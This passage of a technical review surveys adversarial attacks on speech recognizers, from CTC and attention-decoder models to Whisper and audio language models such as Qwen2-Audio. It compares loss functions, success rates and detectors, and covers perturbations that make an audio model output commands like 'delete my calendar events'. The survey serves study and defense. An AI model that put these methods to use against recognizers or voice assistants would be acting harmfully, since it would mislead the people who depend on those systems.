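|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Attention decoder | 66% | 14 dB |
| LSTM | CTC | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer | Attention decoder | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer | CTC | 100% | 40 dB |

With the same encoder, the attention decoder needed a louder perturbation in both cases. The paper suggests that the extra layers may make the gradient less useful. Another possible reason is that one wrong token makes the decoder get the later ones wrong too. But the failed attacks on the two LSTM outputs look equally bad, which doesn't support that explanation. On average, they got about half of the target's words wrong.

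The low success rate on the LSTM decoder doesn't seem typical of such decoders. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) used the same published attack code on three LSTM decoders and got exact matches for 97 or 98 of 100 clips on each. On two Transformers, all 100 attacks succeeded. Their clips lasted at most five seconds, and every target had as many tokens as the original transcript, which may have made the attacks easier.

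Two of their English recognizers differed mainly in whether they used a language model, so comparing them shows whether that exception to the guarantee matters in practice. The attack succeeded on 98 clips with each. The mean distortion was −36.5 dB with the language model and −33.3 dB without it, so the perturbations were, if anything, quieter with it. The attack keeps going until the complete system, including the language model, outputs the target, and only then lowers its cap.

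Pizarro and colleagues also built a detector that assumes attacks leave the recognizer's output less certain than ordinary speech does. One version takes the median probability over the whole vocabulary at each step and averages it over the steps. For the English LSTM without a language model, it ranked an attacked clip as more suspicious than an ordinary one in 99.9% of possible pairs. This fits an attack that stops soon after the recognizer outputs the target, while the recognizer is still far from the near-certainty that a loss below ln 2 requires for a long text. An attacker who knows about the detector can add a penalty that makes this average look ordinary. With the penalty, attacks still succeeded on 99 of 100 clips, but their mean distortion rose from −33 to −14 dB.

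### Recognizers that combine CTC and attention

Some recognizers train one encoder with both losses and also use both outputs in decoding. For a CTC weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, they rank texts by

$$(1-\lambda) \ln P_{\text{att}}(y \mid x) + \lambda \ln P_{\text{CTC}}(y \mid x).$$

The natural objective for a targeted attack is the same mixture of the two losses, $(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{att}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{CTC}}$, and the ln 2 condition still applies. If a text has probability $a$ under the attention decoder and $b$ under CTC, its combined score is the logarithm of $a^{1-\lambda} b^{\lambda}$. This product is at most the weighted average $(1-\lambda)a + \lambda b$, and these averages sum to at most 1 over all texts. If the mixed loss is below ln 2, the target's average is above one half and every other text's is below it, so the target has the highest combined score, although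 the search must still find it.

An attacker can't rely on one of the two losses to control both outputs. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* tested perturbations made for the LSTM recognizer's CTC output on the attention decoder that uses the same encoder. The WER against the target was 86%, so the perturbations had little control over the decoder's output, even though the two outputs share most of the network.

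Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020), in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, did combine the two, but in untargeted, single-step attacks. They changed the network's input features, not the waveform. Each attack starts from the recognizer's own transcript and moves every feature value by $\epsilon = 0.3$ in the direction that makes this transcript less probable.

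Their static-window method adds up the cross-entropy over only a few consecutive tokens. The idea is that one wrong token can spoil the rest, while a sum over the whole sentence might spread the perturbation too thinly. The effect depended heavily on where the window was, and sometimes only nearby words changed. The moving-window method therefore slides the window along the transcript, divides the gradient from each position by its size, and adds the results:

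$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{w} \frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|_1}\Big),$$

where $g_w$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy in window $w$, and $\|g_w\|_1$ is the sum of its absolute values. Without the division, a few windows with large gradients would decide most of the signs.

The joint method computes one perturbation from the attention decoder and one from the CTC loss, then takes a weighted average:

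$$\delta_{\text{joint}} = (1-\xi)\,\delta_{\text{att}} + \xi\,\delta_{\text{CTC}}.$$

This averages two finished perturbations rather than taking the gradient of a mixed loss. Both perturbations contain only the values $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, so with equal weights a feature changes by the full $\epsilon = 0.3$ where they agree and not at all where they disagree. The gradient of a mixed loss would instead follow the loss with the stronger gradient at that point.

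Kürzinger and colleagues tested the methods on two sentences of synthetic speech, one about Peter Piper and one about a present for Christina. The table gives the character error rates they report.

| Sentence | CTC alone | Attention alone | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Piper | 41.3% | 54.3% (moving window) | 34.8% |
| Christina's present | 36.4% | 50.0% (static window) | 31.8% |

The mixture did less damage than either of its parts. A likely reason is that its two parts cancel out on many features, which makes the perturbation smaller. A fair comparison would have scaled the mixture up to the same size as the perturbations from each part alone.

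The absolute figures should be treated with caution. For the static window on the second sentence, the printed output differs from the original by about 11 edits in 50 characters, which is 22%, not the reported 50%. The reported rates may be based on pieces of words instead of characters.

On TEDlium, a collection of recorded talks, the moving window raised the WER from 18–23% to about 90%. Kürzinger and colleagues computed these perturbations from the attention decoder alone, but the WER was just as high when CTC had half the weight in decoding. An untargeted attack carries over to CTC because it only has to disturb the encoder that both outputs depend on. Training the recognizer on such examples lowered the WER under attack to 57–65% and improved the best WER on ordinary recordings from 18.3% to 16.5%.

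Neither window would suit a targeted attack without changes. The loss over a static window leaves out the target tokens outside it, but the attack has to get every token right. A moving window covers every token, but dividing by the gradient's size gives a window that is already correct as much influence as one that is still wrong.

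## Attacks on Whisper and other large pretrained recognizers, 2022 to 2026

Whisper generates text with an attention decoder, so an attacker can use the same teacher-forced cross-entropy loss that worked on Lingvo. In 2022, Olivier and Raj found that the first token of the target was hard to force with the usual method, so they gave it extra weight in the loss. They got exact matches on 52.9% to 100% of clips, depending on the size of the Whisper model. By 2026, attacks on Whisper fine-tuned on LibriSpeech succeeded almost every time.

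### Extra weight on the first token

*Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the special tokens that Whisper's decoder starts with: a start marker and, in the multilingual models, a language tag and a task tag (transcription or translation). The first token of the target comes right after these.

Write $\ell_i = -\ln P(t_i \mid x', t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$ for the cross-entropy of the target's $i$-th token, with the end token last. Olivier and Raj multiply the first term by $1+\lambda$ and renormalize:

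$$\ell_\lambda(x', t) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big[(1+\lambda)\,\ell_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{U+1} \ell_i\Big], \qquad \lambda = 1,$$

where $Z$ is a constant that keeps the loss on its usual scale. With $\lambda = 1$, the first token counts twice.

Suppose a target has four tokens, including the end token, and $Z$ is the sum of the weights. The table compares two altered recordings. In recording A, a wrong first token has probability 0.55.

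| Recording | Probability of first token | Probability of each later token | Ordinary loss (mean) | Weighted loss | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.308 | 0.430 | wrong from the first token on |
| B | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.314 | 0.353 | the target |

The ordinary loss is slightly lower for A, which fails, than for B, which works. The weighted loss is correctly lower for B. The ln 2 guarantee still holds, because the weighted sum (before the division by $Z$) is never smaller than the ordinary one. But the weight never drops to zero as a hinge would, so the descent keeps favouring the first token after it is already right.

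### Why a first token might be hard to change

The first token may be harder to force because it lacks context. Under teacher forcing, each later token is predicted with the preceding target words as context, which can make it likely whatever the audio contains. For example, "you" is likely after "thank" even with little support from the audio. Only the special tokens precede the first token, so the perturbation has to make it likely without help from earlier target words. This explanation is a conjecture, as is the idea that the first token's loss term contributes too little of the gradient when a long target has dozens of other terms.

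A 2026 study of number formats by Pizarro and colleagues, which includes attacks on Whisper, offers some indirect evidence. In one format, 8 of 100 attacks failed, and the WER against the targets over all 100 outputs was 10.36%. The 92 successes contributed no errors, so the failed outputs must have had a WER of roughly 130%, assuming their targets were of average length. They can have contained few, if any, of the target's words, whereas attacks that failed on a late token would have produced most of the target. The high WER fits a failure at the first token, but it also fits an attack that made no progress on any token.

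An attack can change the first token, however. Raina and colleagues trained a single 0.64-second sound to play before any speech. Their loss used only the first token's term, with the end token as the target. Across eight Whisper models, the attack produced empty transcripts for 97.8% to 99.7% of LibriSpeech test clips.

That task is probably easier than producing a chosen first word, because the sound comes before the speech and doesn't have to drown out a spoken word, and because the end token doesn't correspond to any word. The attack failed mostly on long clips. For the multilingual medium model, ordinary transcripts averaged 43 words on clips that the sound failed to silence and 17 on the others. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) reports that a quieter sound can keep most of its effect on smaller Whisper models.

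### Seventeen clips and one target sentence

Olivier and Raj attacked only 17 clips, all with the same target sentence. The lowest success rate, 52.9%, is 9 clips out of 17, and each clip changes the rate by about 6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 17 runs from about 28% to 77%, and even 17 out of 17 is compatible with a true rate of 81%. The test is too small to rank models whose results differ by a few clips. Because it used only one target sentence, it also can't show whether first tokens are difficult in general or just the first token of that sentence.

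They also attacked a smaller recognizer from SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, and made it output the target text for every clip. This suggests that Whisper is somewhat harder to attack, but the recognizers differ in size, training data and design.

Olivier and Raj set an SNR of 30 dB as the threshold for success, yet two of the mean SNRs they report are lower, at 29.5 and 26.6 dB. The mean could not be below 30 dB if every attack in it met the threshold, so either these means include failed attacks or some successes had louder perturbations than the threshold allows. Both means are also below the range of 35 to 45 dB that the abstract gives for the paper's perturbations.

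### What "the Carlini and Wagner attack" came to mean

Researchers also came to use the name "Carlini and Wagner attack" for attacks on recognizers for which Carlini and Wagner never designed a loss. An attack with this name usually combines the recognizer's own training loss with a penalty on the perturbation's size and a cap on its peak, and often omits the per-frame hinge. This combination varies from paper to paper.

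| Paper | Loss under this name | How it limits the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* | The model's loss | No cap; adjusts the penalty's weight to find the smallest success |
| *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* | CTC or cross-entropy, depending on the output layer | Penalty, and a cap that shrinks after each success |
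| *Watch What You Pretrain For* | Sum of two recognizers' CTC losses | Penalty and a fixed cap |
| Pizarro and colleagues (2026) | Each model's loss | Penalty and a cap |

When two papers report different success rates for "the Carlini and Wagner attack", they may have used different losses as well as different recognizers. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* misreports the original results as SNRs of 30 to 40 dB on DeepSpeech 2. Carlini and Wagner attacked the original DeepSpeech, and their −31 and −38 dB figures are not SNRs.

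The measure of success varies too. *Watch What You Pretrain For* reports targeted success of 88.0% on wav2vec 2.0 and 87.2% on HuBERT, a similar recognizer that also learns from unlabelled speech. These figures are 1 minus the WER against the target, not the share of exact matches. Each perturbation also had to work on both recognizers at once. The attack ran for 10,000 steps with parts of the networks randomly switched off, and it kept the version that worked best on a third recognizer. These choices were meant to produce perturbations that carry over to other models, so the success rates on the two attacked models are a poor guide to how well those models resist attack.

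Attacking one recognizer at a time worked better. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* used the CTC loss to attack three versions of wav2vec 2.0, and each version output the exact target text for all 100 clips, at average SNRs of 32 to 35 dB.

### White-box results in 2026

Pizarro and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, attacking four recognizers: wav2vec 2.0 with CTC, an older design with recurrent layers and an attention decoder, a Transformer with an attention decoder and a separate language model, and Whisper. They used the same setup for all four, with 100 attacks on each model in each of three number formats: FP32 (32-bit), FP16 and BF16 (both 16-bit).

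The attacks used each model's training loss. They produced exact matches in 1,191 of 1,200 cases when the recognizer ran in the number format the perturbation was made for. The next table breaks this down, and its last two columns cover perturbations made in FP32 and tested in BF16.

| Recognizer | Exact matches, same format | Segmental SNR | Failures after the switch to BF16 | WER against the target after the switch |
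|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, CTC | 300 of 300 | 17.5–18.5 dB | 83 of 100 | 26% |
| Recurrent, attention | 299 of 300 | 13.3–17.2 dB | 77 of 100 | 34% |
| Transformer, attention | 300 of 300 | 28.3–28.4 dB | 57 of 100 | 44% |
| Whisper | 292 of 300 | 26.3–31.9 dB | 61 of 100 | 66% |

Whisper accounts for eight of the nine failures, all in FP16. That is far from the 9 out of 17 in Olivier and Raj's worst case. The formula printed by Pizarro and colleagues puts no extra weight on the first token, so the weight may be unnecessary when the attack runs long enough. But they based their attack on earlier code by Olivier and Raj, and their Whisper model had additional training on LibriSpeech, so comparing the two tests doesn't isolate the weight's effect.

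The language model in the Transformer's decoder didn't prevent any exact matches. How loud a perturbation has to be depends on more than the output layer. In the 2022 comparison of recognizers with a shared encoder, the attention decoders needed louder perturbations than the CTC outputs. Here, the perturbations for the CTC recognizer were about 10 dB louder than those for the Transformer, but the encoders differed. These figures are segmental SNRs, which average the signal-to-noise ratio over short stretches of audio, so they aren't comparable to Olivier and Raj's 30 dB threshold.

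After the change of format, attacks on the CTC recognizer failed more often than attacks on Whisper but had a much lower WER. Dividing the WER by the share of attacks that failed gives a rough error rate per failed attack: 31% for CTC, 44% for the recurrent recognizer, 78% for the Transformer and 108% for Whisper. A failed attack on the CTC recognizer still produces most of the target, while one on Whisper produces almost none of it, probably because one wrong early token changes the context for everything that follows. This effect may be a better reason to protect the first token than any special resistance that token has.

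The CTC loss remains the standard choice for recognizers with a CTC output, even for defensive uses. In *E2E-VGuard*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use it on wav2vec 2.0 to protect people's voices from cloning. Some cloning services automatically transcribe stolen recordings and train on the audio and transcripts together, so wrong transcripts spoil the training. They chose readable target sentences so that the thief would be less likely to notice the wrong transcripts. They warn that a short target on a long recording may leave the end of the original text in place, so they match the target's length to the recording.

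Protopopov's over-the-air attack also used the CTC loss on wav2vec 2.0. When it failed, the transcript was mostly still close to the target. The best file had an average word error rate (WER) against the target of 9% over its ten playings, compared with 44% for the file made without the masking penalty.

### Speech-language models

Newer systems connect an audio encoder to a large language model that can answer questions about a recording as well as transcribe it. Qwen2-Audio, for example, joins Whisper's encoder to a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked it with a loss based on perplexity, which is the exponential of the mean cross-entropy:

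$$\mathcal{L} = e^{m}, \qquad m = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(t_i \mid x', s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}), \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L} = e^{m}\,\nabla m,$$

where $s$ is the text prompt. The gradient points in the same direction as that of ordinary cross-entropy, but it is longer when the target is improbable. At a mean cross-entropy of 5 the factor is 148, and at 0.1 it is 1.1. Houdini's factor does the opposite and fades as the target becomes more distant. Sadasivan and colleagues used plain gradient steps, for which this length matters. An optimizer such as Adam would cancel much of it.

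The experiments used three commands, ranging from "Hey Qwen" to "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events", with clips of two and four seconds and two limits on loudness. In all 12 settings, every output matched the command exactly. The prompt was empty and the audio was adversarial noise with no recording underneath, so the attack had no spoken words to suppress.

The result is also stronger than it looks because Sadasivan and colleagues drew ten random outputs from the model in each setting, so the target had to be very probable, not just more probable than the alternatives. If its probability had been 0.95, the chance of 120 matches in a row would have been about 0.2%. This assumes that the sampling closely followed the model's probabilities. If it strongly favoured the top token, a less probable target could have produced the same matches.

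Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked the same model without using the language model at all. They had a speech synthesizer read the command aloud and ran the result through the encoder, which gives one vector $b_i$ per frame. The attack then makes the vectors $a_i$ of the perturbed recording point in the same directions:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{\langle a_i, b_i\rangle}{\|a_i\|_2\,\|b_i\|_2}\right).$$

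This brings back a fixed alignment, since the synthesized speech determines which frame should contain which part of the command. The loss also contains no text, so a low value makes the target likely only if the language model responds similarly to similar vectors, which it usually does. One perturbation per command, added to 1,000 recordings from each of three collections, produced exact matches for 92.6% of recordings with "Unlock the door", 91.5% with "I will delete your data" and 72.8% with "Hey Qwen". The "Hey Qwen" figure also counts misspellings such as "quinn". That command's lowest rate was 61%, on one-second clips.

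Ziv and colleagues also ran ordinary cross-entropy through the whole model for 1,000 steps. The encoder loss used 7.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 15.5 and took 2 minutes instead of 7.5. They compare the two losses only on speed and memory, so it is unclear whether matching the encoder's vectors raises or lowers the success rate.

### From CTC recognizers to Whisper

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tested whether untargeted perturbations made with the CTC loss on another recognizer also work on Whisper, which would help an attacker who can't compute gradients through Whisper. They trained a network that takes the start of a sentence as input and generates a perturbation for the next three seconds, at an SNR of 20 dB. On wav2vec 2.0, the recognizer used in training, the perturbations raised the WER from 2% to as much as 36%. On HuBERT, they raised it from about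 2% to as much as 19%. Whisper-small's WER stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its ordinary 4% under each of four variants of the attack.

Xie and colleagues conclude that such perturbations don't transfer from CTC recognizers to sequence-to-sequence recognizers, which have a decoder like Whisper's. They suggest three reasons: the decoder can use context to override damaged sounds, Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of labelled audio, and it takes spectrograms as input instead of raw waveforms. The experiment can't show which of these matter, because Whisper-small differs from the CTC recognizers in all three ways.

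Earlier results suggest that the decoder alone does not stop an attack. The perturbations in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, made with the CTC loss on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, raised the WER of three recognizers with attention decoders from between 2% and 4% to 63%, 86% and 91%. They were also 10 dB quieter relative to the speech. However, they gave the attacker almost no control over the text, with word-level targeted success of 6% to 7%. That attack spent 10,000 steps on each recording and covered all of it, whereas Xie and colleagues' network produces its perturbation in one pass and covers three seconds. The failure on Whisper-small may therefore come from a weaker attack combined with Whisper's training or input format, rather than from the type of decoder.

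### Few direct comparisons

None of these targeted attacks compares two losses on the same output of the same recognizer. The comparisons from 2026 use untargeted attacks. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) compares the CTC loss of the true transcript with the squared change in the network's last hidden layer, at matched SNRs, in attacks on wav2vec 2.0 and the similar WavLM. The same design could test targeted losses if a target text replaced the true one, but the second objective would need a recording of the target to match, as in Ziv and colleagues' attack.

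*SoundBreak* (2026) compares seven objectives by how much their perturbations raise Whisper's WER. An objective based on the language model's loss raised it by 97 percentage points, one based on the cosine similarity of encoder outputs raised it by 96, and the other five raised it by 4 to 49. But the perturbations weren't held to the same loudness. The scale-invariant SNR was −11.5 dB for the language-model objective, so the distortion had about 14 times as much energy as the speech, and −1.8 dB for the encoder objective, or about 1.5 times as much. The encoder objective raised WER almost as much with far less noise, but at these levels the noise alone could make much of the speech unintelligible, whatever the loss function.
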